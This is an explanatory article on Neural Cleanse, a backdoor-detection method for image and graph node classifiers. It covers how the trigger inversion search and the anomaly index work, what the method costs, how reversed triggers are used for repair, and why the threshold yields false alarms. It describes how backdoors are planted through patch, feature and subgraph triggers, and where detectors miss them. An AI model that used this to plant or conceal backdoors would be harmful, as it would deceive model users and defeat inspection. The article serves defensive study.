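# Neural Cleanse and the detection of backdoors by minimal perturbation: how the test works and why it can miss backdoors in graph node classifiers

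## What is a backdoor in a classifier, and what can someone inspecting the model see?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of road signs into "stop", "yield" and so on. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model then puts the input in a class the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. On all other inputs it works as its user expects. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed a way to examine a trained image classifier for a backdoor without having seen the trigger. It is harder to say whether the same test works on graph neural networks, which classify things partly by what they are connected to.

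Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a network that is already trained. Backdoors became a concern because a dishonest supplier can exploit this. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that read a stop sign as a speed limit when a special sticker was on it. The user in their scenario checks the model only by measuring its accuracy on held-out labelled images. A backdoored model passes that check because none of those images carries the sticker. Retraining may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US model to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

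Wang and colleagues reproduced this kind of attack on a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. Their trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 image. The model put 97.40% of trigger-carrying inputs in the target class, a share called the attack success rate. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 96.51%, against 96.83% for the same network trained on clean data. That gap is about 40 extra mistakes on a test set of about 12,600 images, and a user who has only the backdoored model has no clean version to compare it with.

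### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, though the two are easy to confuse. To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a model that nobody has tampered with and searches for a slight change to one input that flips its classification. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in such a model, whereas a backdoor is something the attacker puts into the model. Wang and colleagues add that an adversarial change works on one image but fails on others, while a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images.

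That second difference usually holds, but not always. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that a single, barely visible change can make an unmodified network misclassify most natural images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats these as ordinary adversarial changes with the extra constraint that the change must be the same for every input. So an inspector who finds one change that pushes many inputs into the class "stop" has not yet shown that the model has a backdoor, because models without backdoors have such changes too.

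A detector needs some other sign that the change is suspicious, and there may be no neutral way to choose one. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Every detector therefore has to assume something about how backdoors differ from what a model would learn anyway. Neural Cleanse assumes the difference is one of size, so it searches for the smallest change that sends all inputs to a given class and suspects the class if that change is unusually small.

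### What the inspector has

Suppose a company has downloaded the traffic-sign model and wants to know whether to trust it. Wang and colleagues assume that the company's inspector has the trained model's weights, a set of correctly labelled samples, and enough computing power to test and modify the network. Besides running the model on pictures, the inspector can use the weights to calculate how the output would shift if any given pixel changed a little, which makes a systematic search possible.

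The inspector does not have the doctored training images, and does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether there is a backdoor. Trying triggers one by one is impractical. Even if the inspector knew that the trigger was a 4-by-4 patch of only black and white pixels, there would be 65,536 possible patches to try in each of 841 positions, and real triggers can have any shape and colour.

The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) sorts defenders by access. A white-box defender knows the model's internals and how it was trained, while a black-box defender sees only inputs and outputs. The inspector here falls in between, able to see the whole model but not how it was trained. Wang and colleagues also assume that most classes have no backdoor, because an attacker who values stealth will not risk planting many. The assumption is reasonable, but the test depends on it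 because it judges each class against the rest.

Judging a finished model in this way, or model inspection, is only one kind of backdoor defence. Another is filtering the training data, where the defender suspects that some of the data is poisoned and wants to find the bad samples. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this problem for graphs in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*. Their defender has the whole poisoned training graph but does not know which nodes the attacker altered or what the target class is. They report finding the altered nodes with 98.52% precision and 94.57% recall. These results are impressive, but the method cannot help someone who has downloaded a model and has no access to its training graph.

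A defender can also check each new input for a trigger while the model is in use. Wang and colleagues build a filter that does this, but only after their test has recovered a likely trigger. The three tasks require different evidence and have different measures of success, so doing well at one is little evidence of doing well at another. NIST lists "trigger reconstruction" and "model inspection" separately. Neural Cleanse does both, because it reconstructs candidate triggers to judge whether the model has a backdoor.

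### Graphs and neighbourhood aggregation

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. In a citation graph, the nodes are papers and an edge means that one paper cites the other. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describes it. A paper's features might record which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. A graph neural network computes a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours, and repeats this step several times, a process called neighbourhood aggregation.

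For example, suppose a graph has five papers, A to E, with edges between A and B, A and C, C and D, and D and E. Each paper has a single feature, which is 1 if the paper contains the word "neural" and 0 otherwise. Only B contains the word. In each round, every node replaces its number with the average of its own number and its neighbours' numbers.

| Node | Neighbours | Feature | After round one | After round two |
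|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 0 | 1/3 | 5/18 |
| B | A | 1 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| C | A, D | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| D | C, E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information from B reaches A in the first round and C in the second. If D's feature changes from 0 to 1, A's number after two rounds rises from 5/18 to 7/18. A and D share no edge, but the change reaches A through C. If E's feature changes instead, A's number stays the same, because E is three steps away and there are only two rounds. In general, a network with $K$ rounds, or layers, lets a node influence others at most $K$ steps away. The influence also weakens along the way, so a change of 1 in D's feature changes A's number by 1/9.

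Real networks add trainable parts to this averaging. The standard version comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, whose rule for one layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}$ holds the original features. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ holds the edges, including an extra edge from every node to itself so that the node keeps some of its own information. The matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of edges at each node, and the two factors containing it scale the sum, much as the averaging did above. $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Kipf and Welling mostly used two layers, so their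 predictions for a paper depend on papers up to two citations away.

### Classifying graphs and classifying nodes

Some classifiers assign one label to a whole graph. For example, they predict whether a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, is active against a virus. The network pools all the node representations into one and classifies that. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) uses a dataset of 2,000 such molecules with about 16 nodes each. Each input is a separate object, as in image classification, so altering one molecule does not affect the others.

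Node classification assigns a label to each node in a graph, for instance the research field of every paper in a citation graph. The network classifies each node using the part of the graph within reach of that node, and these parts overlap. In the five-paper example with two layers, changing D's features can alter the predictions for A, C and E as well as for D, whereas a sticker on one photograph doesn't affect the predictions for other photographs. New nodes may join later, such as users who have just signed up to a social network, but they are also connected to a graph by edges.

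The usual test beds are three citation graphs. Kipf and Welling give their sizes:

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 |

According to *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (2019), Cora's graph has 78 separate pieces and CiteSeer's has 438. The papers in each dataset still count as one graph here, because the network processes them together and nearby papers affect each other's labels. PubMed gives the inspector three classes to compare (last column), while the traffic-sign model gave 43.

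### What a trigger on a node looks like

A node-level backdoor changes the predicted label of single nodes, and its trigger usually takes one of two forms.

The attacker may change the node's own features. Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task*, overwrite a few entries in a node's feature list with fixed values and leave all the edges unchanged. This trigger is the most similar to the white square, because it also sets a small part of the input to a fixed pattern and leaves the rest as it was. Their average attack success rates on four datasets ranged from 87.8% to 98.9%.

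The attacker may instead leave the node untouched and attach a small subgraph to it as the trigger, often of only three nodes, with its own features and edges. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of fake accounts that link themselves to a real user in a social network. The subgraph affects the victim only through aggregation. If a new paper F, which contains the word "neural", is attached to paper A in the example above, A's number after one round changes from 1/3 to 1/2. F adds its own feature to the average and reduces the weight of everything else in it from 1/3 to 1/4. An attacker may well find this form more practical, since creating a few accounts is easier than editing someone else's profile.

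Triggers of either form can be universal or adaptive. A universal trigger is one fixed pattern that works on all inputs, like the white square. An adaptive trigger is computed by the attacker for each input, usually with a second network trained to do this, so two nodes may receive quite different subgraphs. Xi and colleagues compared the two kinds on a graph of Bitcoin transactions, where the better of their universal triggers succeeded on 68.6% of the nodes within its reach and the adaptive one on 89.7%. On a graph of Facebook pages, the rates were 59.6% and 69.1%. They attributed the adaptive trigger's advantage to the variety of local structure in a large graph, where a pattern that suits one neighbourhood may suit another badly.

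The distinction matters more to an inspector than one would guess from those success rates. NIST observes that methods based on trigger reconstruction or model inspection generally assume a fixed pattern. Neural Cleanse clearly does, since for each class it looks for one change that works on every input.

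## How does Neural Cleanse find the smallest trigger for each class?

Neural Cleanse is based on the idea that a classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and that a large enough change moves an input from one region into another. Suppose inputs lie along a line from 0 to 30, and a model puts those below 10 in class A, those from 10 to 20 in class B and the rest in class C. A single shift that moves every input into A has to be a little over 20, because it must work even for the input at 30. Now suppose someone also trains the model to put an input in A whenever a second measurement, such as the brightness of one corner, is above 2. If that measurement is normally 0, increasing it by just over 2 moves any input into A. Wang and colleagues call this a "shortcut", and they look for it by measuring how far inputs have to move to get into each class.

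### A bound and an assumption

Let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the size of the smallest single change that sends every input to class $t$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger. If the trigger works on every input, then

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t|.$$

For any classifier, the smallest change that sends every input to class $t$ can't be larger than the backdoor's trigger, because the trigger is itself such a change.

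The method also needs a claim about the other classes:

$$|T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is far smaller than the smallest change that would send every input to any class without a backdoor. Wang and colleagues present both this claim and the first as "observations", but only the first follows from the definitions. They argue for the second on the grounds that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed will keep the trigger small. That is a good reason to expect a small trigger, but it doesn't show how large a change the other classes would need, which depends on the data and on what the model has learned from them. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, give the example of a face dataset in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses. A normally trained model may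 treat the glasses as a sign of that person. Adding them to other faces would then be a small change that sends those faces to that person's class, even though nobody has tampered with it.

The bound is slightly less certain in practice than in theory. The traffic-sign trigger works on 97.40% of inputs, but the search looks for a change that works on more than 99%, which could in principle be larger than the attacker's trigger. The search may also stop before it reaches the smallest change, so the size it returns is an upper estimate of $\delta_{\forall\to t}$.

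### The search for one class

The inspector picks a class, treats it as if it were the target class, and searches for the smallest trigger that would send everything there. This is trigger inversion, and its result is the reversed trigger for that class. The search needs one formula that covers triggers of every shape, position and colour. Wang and colleagues use

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

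Here $x_{i,j,c}$ is the original value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, in colour channel $c$. The pattern $\Delta$ is an image of the same size that holds the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel is unchanged. A value of 0.3 mixes 30% pattern with 70% original. The white square on the traffic signs has a mask of 1 on 16 pixels and 0 on the other 1,008. Earlier attacks used only zeros and ones, but allowing fractions lets the inspector adjust the mask gradually.

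The search then solves

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 \qquad \text{for } x \in X.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model $f$ gives to the candidate class $y_t$. It is close to zero when the model gives the altered image a high probability of belonging to $y_t$. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of its values and equals 16 for the white square. $\lambda$ sets how much a larger mask counts against a trigger. $X$ is a set of clean images. Wang and colleagues used the training images and found that half of the test images worked about as well.

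The norm measures how much of the picture the trigger covers, regardless of its colours. Painting a black pixel white adds the same amount to the norm as painting it dark grey, provided the mask is 1 both times. The search can therefore often lower the norm by choosing an extreme colour and blending in less of it. But even a faint change has a large norm if it covers the whole picture. Blending 10% of some pattern into all 1,024 pixels gives a norm of 102.4, more than six times that of the white square, though a person might notice the square sooner.

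No single value of $\lambda$ suits every class. If $\lambda$ is too low, the search returns a trigger larger than necessary, and if it is too high, the search returns one too small to work. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search to keep the success rate above 99%, and they report that detection is not sensitive to the exact threshold.

In each step, the published code (Wang, 2018, *visualizer.py*) runs through a series of batches of 32 images and averages the success rate over them. The value of $\lambda$ starts at zero, so at first only misclassification counts. After ten steps in a row with at least 99% success, the program sets $\lambda$ to a small starting value. It then multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5 after every ten successful steps in a row and divides it by about 1.84 after every ten unsuccessful ones. The program stores the smallest mask that has reached 99%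 success and by default returns that mask, even if later ones were worse. It stops early if 20 steps in a row bring no improvement of more than 1% on the stored mask, as long as $\lambda$ has by then gone both up and down.

In each step, a standard optimiser called Adam adjusts all the mask values and colours together, scaling each adjustment separately. Each mask value must stay between 0 and 1, so Adam adjusts an unrestricted number instead, and the program converts that number to a value in the allowed range with a tanh function.

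These settings vary between implementations. The *art.defences.transformer.poisoning* module in the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox keeps the 99% threshold and the factor of 1.5, but by default it changes $\lambda$ after five steps instead of ten. It also defaults to the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives the white square a size of 4. Anyone comparing its output with the published numbers should change the norm first.

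The inspector repeats the search for every class, resetting $\lambda$ and the optimiser each time. The traffic-sign model has 43 classes, so the inspector runs 43 searches and gets a reversed trigger and a mask norm from each.

Any evidence the search produces is in the size of the mask, because the adjustment of $\lambda$ makes the success rates nearly equal. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adapted Neural Cleanse to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The reversed trigger for the class they examined succeeded 99.64% of the time with a clean model and between 99.34% and 99.52% with models backdoored in four different ways. The mask norm was 9,875 for the clean model and between 575 and 4,896 for the backdoored models.

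### One search on a four-pixel image

Take greyscale images with four pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model with two classes. The model computes a score for class $t$,

$$s = -5 + 3(p_1 + p_2 + p_3) + 10\,p_4,$$

and turns it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. It chooses $t$ whenever $s$ is above 0. Ordinary images of class $t$ are white in the first three pixels and black in the fourth, which gives a score of 4. Ordinary images of the other class are black all over and score −5. The large weight on the fourth pixel is the backdoor. An attacker has trained the model to put any image whose fourth pixel is white in class $t$, so the attacker's trigger has a mask norm of 1.

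The inspector, who knows none of this, searches for a trigger for class $t$ using a black image. Every mask value and every pattern value starts at 0.5, which gives each pixel a brightness of 0.25. The score is −0.25 and the probability is 0.44, so this trigger doesn't work yet. Raising the mask on any one of the first three pixels would lower the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.84 per unit, and raising it on the fourth would do so at a rate of 2.81. The same rates apply to the pattern. A plain gradient step (simpler than Adam) raises each value by 0.1 times its rate, which raises the probability to 0.98. The trigger now works, but it covers more of the image than before.

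Next, the program sets $\lambda$ to a positive value, say 0.1. Increasing the fourth pixel's mask value would now lower the cross-entropy by 0.118 per unit, slightly more than the penalty of 0.1. For each of the other pixels, the reduction is only 0.027, so their mask values shrink to zero. The penalty doesn't apply to the pattern, so the fourth pixel's colour goes all the way to white. As $\lambda$ rises in steps of 1.5, the remaining mask value falls. The last four rows of the table show where the search settles at four values of $\lambda$.

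| $\lambda$ | Mask on each of pixels 1 to 3 | Mask on pixel 4 | Norm | Probability of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.44 |
| 0 (after one step) | 0.58 | 0.78 | 2.53 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1.14 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3.84 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 5.77 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

At $\lambda = 5.77$ the image returns to the other class, so the program lowers $\lambda$ again. The smallest mask that worked has a norm just over 0.50.

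The search for the other class starts from an ordinary image of class $t$ and has to lower its score from 4 to below 0. The only way to do this is to darken the first three pixels, which takes a total mask of just over 1.33. Reaching class $t$ therefore takes a much smaller mask than reaching the other class. Two classes are enough to show how the search works, but too few for the outlier test that follows it. The reversed trigger for $t$ is also only half the size of the attacker's. The model assigns class $t$ as soon as the fourth pixel is brighter than mid-grey, so the penalty on the mask shrinks the trigger to just above that level.

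### How reversed triggers compare with the real ones

Wang and colleagues knew the real triggers, so they could compare the reversed triggers with them. They had backdoored four models themselves, using white squares as triggers: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), the one for German traffic signs (GTSRB), and two for faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). They also tested two face models that other researchers had backdoored with the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons.

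| Model | Norm of original trigger | Norm of reversed trigger | Reversed as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

All six reversed triggers are smaller than the originals, as expected from the bound. They also work at least as well as the originals, and each succeeds on more than 97.5% of images. In the first four models, the reversed trigger appears in the same corner as the white square, but some pixels are missing or, in the colour models, no longer white.

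Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the difference in size. First, a model that learns to recognise a trigger may not learn its exact shape and colour, so the change that activates the backdoor most effectively can differ from the trigger the attacker used in training. Second, the search penalises size, so it drops any pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor, much as it thinned the fourth pixel in the example above.

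In the two Trojan models, the reversed trigger looks different from the original and appears elsewhere in the image. Wang and colleagues attribute this to side effects of the attack. Tuning the network to respond to a few chosen neurons also disturbs others, so many other patterns activate the backdoor too, and the search finds a small one. A comparison of neurons supports this explanation. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for the original trigger and the 1% that mattered most for the reversed one. The number of neurons in both sets, divided by the number in either set, was 0.892 for the traffic-sign model but only 0.104 for Trojan Square. The search had more or less recovered the attacker's trigger in the traffic-sign model, but in Trojan Square it had found another way to activate the same backdoor.

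This hardly matters for detection, because the test only needs a small change to be enough to reach the target class. Missing the smallest trigger altogether matters more, and Tao and colleagues show that this can happen. The formula multiplies the mask by the pattern, so the effect of changing one depends on the current value of the other, and the search can get stuck where no small adjustment helps even though a much better trigger exists. In a normally trained model, they looked for a trigger that makes the model classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse returned one that altered 725 pixels, most of them only slightly, and succeeded on 66% of images. Setting the smallest mask values to zero didn't fix this, because the success rate fell quickly once about 150 pixels were left. Their own search, which doesn't use a mask, found a trigger of 39 pixels that succeeded on 83%.

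Those are counts of altered pixels, and a trigger with many faint pixels does better on the mask norm. Still, the inspector is comparing norms found by searches that may have worked better for some classes than for others. If the search stalls on the target class, that class looks more ordinary than it is, and if it stalls on a clean class, the gap between the two looks wider. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the reversed triggers also tend to get worse as networks get deeper.

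### What the search costs

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. On the YouTube Face model, Wang and colleagues averaged 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes on one graphics card. They estimated that a full analysis of the larger Trojan models, with 2,622 classes each, would take up to 17 days.

The search finds a rough answer early and spends most of its time refining it, so Neural Cleanse saves time by completing the search for only some of the classes. After each iteration, it ranks the classes by the size of their current masks. On YouTube Face, about 80 of the 100 classes with the smallest masks stayed the same from one iteration to the next after the first ten, and the target class's rank settled after about twelve. Neural Cleanse stops all the searches once the top 100 has kept more than half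 of its members for ten iterations in a row, which took 35 minutes. It then completes the search for those 100 classes and for another 100 chosen at random, which are needed to estimate how much the sizes of ordinary triggers vary. This took another 44 minutes, for a total of 1.3 hours, a quarter of the original time.

The full search is still slow on newer hardware. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, timed Neural Cleanse on a machine with two RTX 3090 graphics cards. It took 383 seconds for a model with the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, 73 minutes for a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, and more than 24 hours for a model with 200 classes. The time per class also rose, from 38 seconds to 102 and then to more than 430.

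Some other kinds of model require many more searches. An object detector, for example, finds and labels several things in one picture, so a scanner may have to consider each pair of original and target classes and each place where a trigger could go. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours to examine one such model, 300 times the limit of ten minutes. Scanning time is a bigger problem for a site that hosts thousands of models and wants to scan each new upload than for a company that downloads one traffic-sign classifier and can surely spare an hour to check it.

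### Unlearning the backdoor with the reversed trigger

If the test flags a class, the user can repair the model with the reversed trigger instead of discarding it. Wang and colleagues take a clean sample of 10% of the original training data, add the reversed trigger to a fifth of those images, and keep the correct labels. They then train the model on this sample for a single pass. Because the images with the trigger are correctly labeled, such as a stop sign labeled "stop", the model unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class.

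The table gives the success rate of the attacker's original trigger before and after this treatment. For comparison, Wang and colleagues also retrained each model with the original trigger instead of the reversed one, and with no trigger.

| Model | Before | After, with reversed trigger | After, with original trigger | After, with clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
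| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |

Retraining the traffic-sign model with the reversed trigger removes the backdoor as well as retraining with the original trigger does, while retraining on clean images alone removes almost none of it. Accuracy on ordinary images falls from 96.51% to 92.91% with the reversed trigger. The trigger probably does not cause this drop, since retraining on clean images alone lowers accuracy slightly more, to 92.02%. The Trojan Square result is weaker evidence of the reversed trigger's quality, because clean images alone remove most of that backdoor.

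Repairing a model by retraining it on images with the reversed trigger added depends on having found the right class and something close to its trigger. Jindal and colleagues tested this on backdoored CLIP models. They found the triggers with their own search method, which allows only faint changes to the images. Retraining with the reversed trigger for the target class cut the average attack success rate from 84.4% to 6.1%. Random noise cut it only to 52.7%, and the reversed trigger for a wrong class cut it only to 47.0%.

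The inspector has no copy of the attacker's trigger, though, and can check the repair only with the reversed trigger, which can mislead. Wang and colleagues also tried a repair that takes less computation, switching off the neurons that responded most strongly to the reversed trigger. On Trojan Square, when they switched off 30% of the neurons in one layer, the reversed trigger's success rate dropped to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3% of images.

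## How does an unusually small trigger become evidence, and how many classes does that take?

The search produces one mask norm for each class. In the backdoored traffic-sign model, the norm for the target class was 14.71. If the other 42 classes also had norms of about 15, the target class would look ordinary, so Neural Cleanse compares each norm with the rest and flags a class whose norm is abnormally small.

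### The anomaly index

Let $L_1, \dots, L_N$ be the norms for the $N$ classes and $M$ their median. The median absolute deviation, written $S$ here, is the median distance of the norms from $M$:

$$S = \operatorname{median}\big(|L_1 - M|, \dots, |L_N - M|\big).$$

The anomaly index of class $i$ is its own distance from the median, divided by a multiple of $S$:

$$A_i = \frac{|L_i - M|}{1.4826\,S}.$$

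If a backdoored traffic-sign model has a median norm of 64.5 and a median absolute deviation of 8.93, a class with a norm of 16.1 is 48.4 below the median. Dividing 48.4 by 1.4826 × 8.93 gives an index of about 3.7.

An outlier distorts both the mean and the standard deviation. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, note that in a sample of $n$ values, no value can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. With ten values the limit is 2.85, so a rule that flags values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean can never flag any. The median and the median absolute deviation stay finite even if nearly half of the values are arbitrarily extreme. This protection depends on most of the classes being clean, so an attacker can remove it by infecting many classes.

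The constant 1.4826 comes from the normal distribution. Half of all normal values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the median absolute deviation is 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, converts it to one standard deviation. In an example from NIST's statistics handbook, a sample of 10,000 random normal numbers has a standard deviation of 0.997 and a median absolute deviation of 0.681, which becomes 1.01 when multiplied by 1.4826. For a large normal sample, the anomaly index is therefore roughly the number of standard deviations between a value and the centre. The conversion is much less reliable in small samples, where *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), a simulation study, describes the bias as serious.

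### The threshold of 2 and the "95%"

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median. An unusually large norm means only that the class is hard to reach, which is not a sign of a backdoor.

The Neural Cleanse paper states that a value with an anomaly index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, and that an index above 3 indicates a more than 99.7% probability that the model is infected. Qiu and colleagues likewise take an index above 2 to mean that a model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. Both percentages come from the normal distribution, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre and 99.7% within three.

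That 95% is the share of ordinary values that fall inside the limits, not the probability that a value outside them comes from a backdoor. That probability also depends on how common backdoors are and how often the test catches them. The false-alarm rate for a single class is 2.3% rather than 5%, because only unusually small values count and 2.3% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre.

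The norms may not be normally distributed. They can't be negative, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is asymmetric. They cite later statistical work showing that the median absolute deviation also works for asymmetric distributions. It is still a sensible measure of spread, but without normality we can't infer that 2.3% of clean classes will fall below the threshold, so that rate has to be measured by experiment.

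### Results on the first six models

All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean versions all had indices below 2. In each backdoored model, the trigger found for the target class had a smaller norm than the trigger found for any clean class.

The test also flagged some clean classes in the backdoored models. If the norms of the clean classes were normally distributed, it would flag 2.3% of those classes on average. The last column of the table shows how many that would be.

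| Backdoored model | Classes | Clean classes flagged | Expected if norms were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 0 | 1.0 |
| PubFig | 65 | 0 | 1.5 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 23 | 29 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 1 | 60 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 0 | 60 |

The 23 false flags in YouTube Face are 1.8% of the clean classes, slightly fewer than the normal distribution predicts. The two Trojan models have only one false flag between them, which is surprising because the normal distribution predicts about 120. Wang and colleagues used the shortened search on these models, but it still completes the 100 classes with the smallest masks, so it should not have missed many false flags. The norms in these models probably have a much shorter lower tail than a normal distribution. The same must be true of the clean YouTube Face model, where the test flagged none of the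 1,283 classes.

Wang and colleagues don't regard the false flags as a problem in practice. The flagged classes really are easier to reach than the others, which is useful to know, and repairing them along with the target class lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That is a fair answer for someone who intends to repair the model anyway, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to accept a model or whether to accuse its supplier of tampering.

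Six backdoored models and their clean counterparts are also too few to measure a false-alarm rate. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, tested more clean models and found that the threshold of 2 sometimes produces many false alarms. In their worst reported example, it flagged six of ten clean traffic-sign models built with MobileNet, a compact image network. They ran each search three times from different starting points and kept the smallest trigger, so a single bad search is unlikely to explain the result.

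They called the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and instead measured the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model has a higher index than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For ordinary backdoors, this probability was 0.84 on the MobileNet traffic-sign models and between 0.8 and 1 on all six combinations of dataset and network they tried. So the index helps distinguish backdoored models from clean ones even where the threshold of 2 is badly placed. Choosing a better threshold would require a set of clean models of the same kind, which someone who downloads a model because training one is too expensive is unlikely to have.

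### Testing many classes at once

A model counts as suspicious if the trigger found for any of its classes has a low enough norm, so every additional class is another chance of a false alarm. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate this with a value three standard deviations above the centre of a normal distribution. A single random value is at least that high with a probability of 0.00135. For the largest of 40 values the probability is 0.053, and for the largest of 100 it is 0.126.

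For a threshold two standard deviations out at the low end, the same calculation gives a probability of $1 - 0.977^N$ that at least one of $N$ clean classes falls below it. This probability is 21% for ten classes and 63% for 43, if the norms are normally distributed and independent and their spread is known exactly. The 63% is close to the six in ten models that Tian and colleagues saw with 43 classes, but ten models are too few to draw much from the match.

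These rates change how the "95%" should be read. Suppose a website hosts 1,000 models with ten classes each, and ten of the models have backdoors. If the test catches all ten and flags 21% of the clean models, it flags about 218 models in total, of which fewer than 5% have a backdoor.

The number of classes also affects how to read a high index. In the YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 classes, the target class had an index of 3.91. Among 1,283 normally distributed values, the smallest is at least 3.91 standard deviations below the centre about 6% of the time. Among 43 values, the number of classes in the traffic-sign model, the smallest is at least three standard deviations below the centre about equally often. So an index of 3.91 in the face model is roughly as surprising as an index of 3 in the traffic-sign model, and neither justifies anything close to the 99.7% certainty that Wang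 and colleagues attach to an index above 3.

A higher threshold is the obvious remedy. Iglewicz and Hoaglin, who call the same score the "modified Z-score", recommend a cut-off of 3.5 and treat values beyond it as needing further investigation. In their simulations with normal data, limiting false alarms to 5% of samples required a cut-off of 4.19 for samples of ten values and 3.60 for samples of 40. Smaller samples need a higher cut-off because the median absolute deviation is less certain when estimated from fewer values. These figures count outliers at both ends, so a test that counts only small values would raise about half as many false alarms at the same cut-offs.

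Another remedy is to replace the index with a test whose false-alarm rate the inspector can choose. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) describes one that searches for a separate change for every ordered pair of classes, such as from "stop" to "yield". The inspector takes the reciprocal of each change's size, so that small changes become large numbers, and fits a skewed distribution to these numbers. The inspector then calculates the probability that the largest would be at least as large as it is if there were no backdoor. If the inspector rejects models for which this probability is below 0.05, about 5% of clean models should be rejected, provided the fitted distribution is right.

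*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses a variant that leaves out the candidate class's own values when fitting the distribution, so that a backdoor can't distort the standard for judging it. It also corrects for the number of classes. If the smallest probability for any of $K$ classes is $p$, the corrected value is

$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

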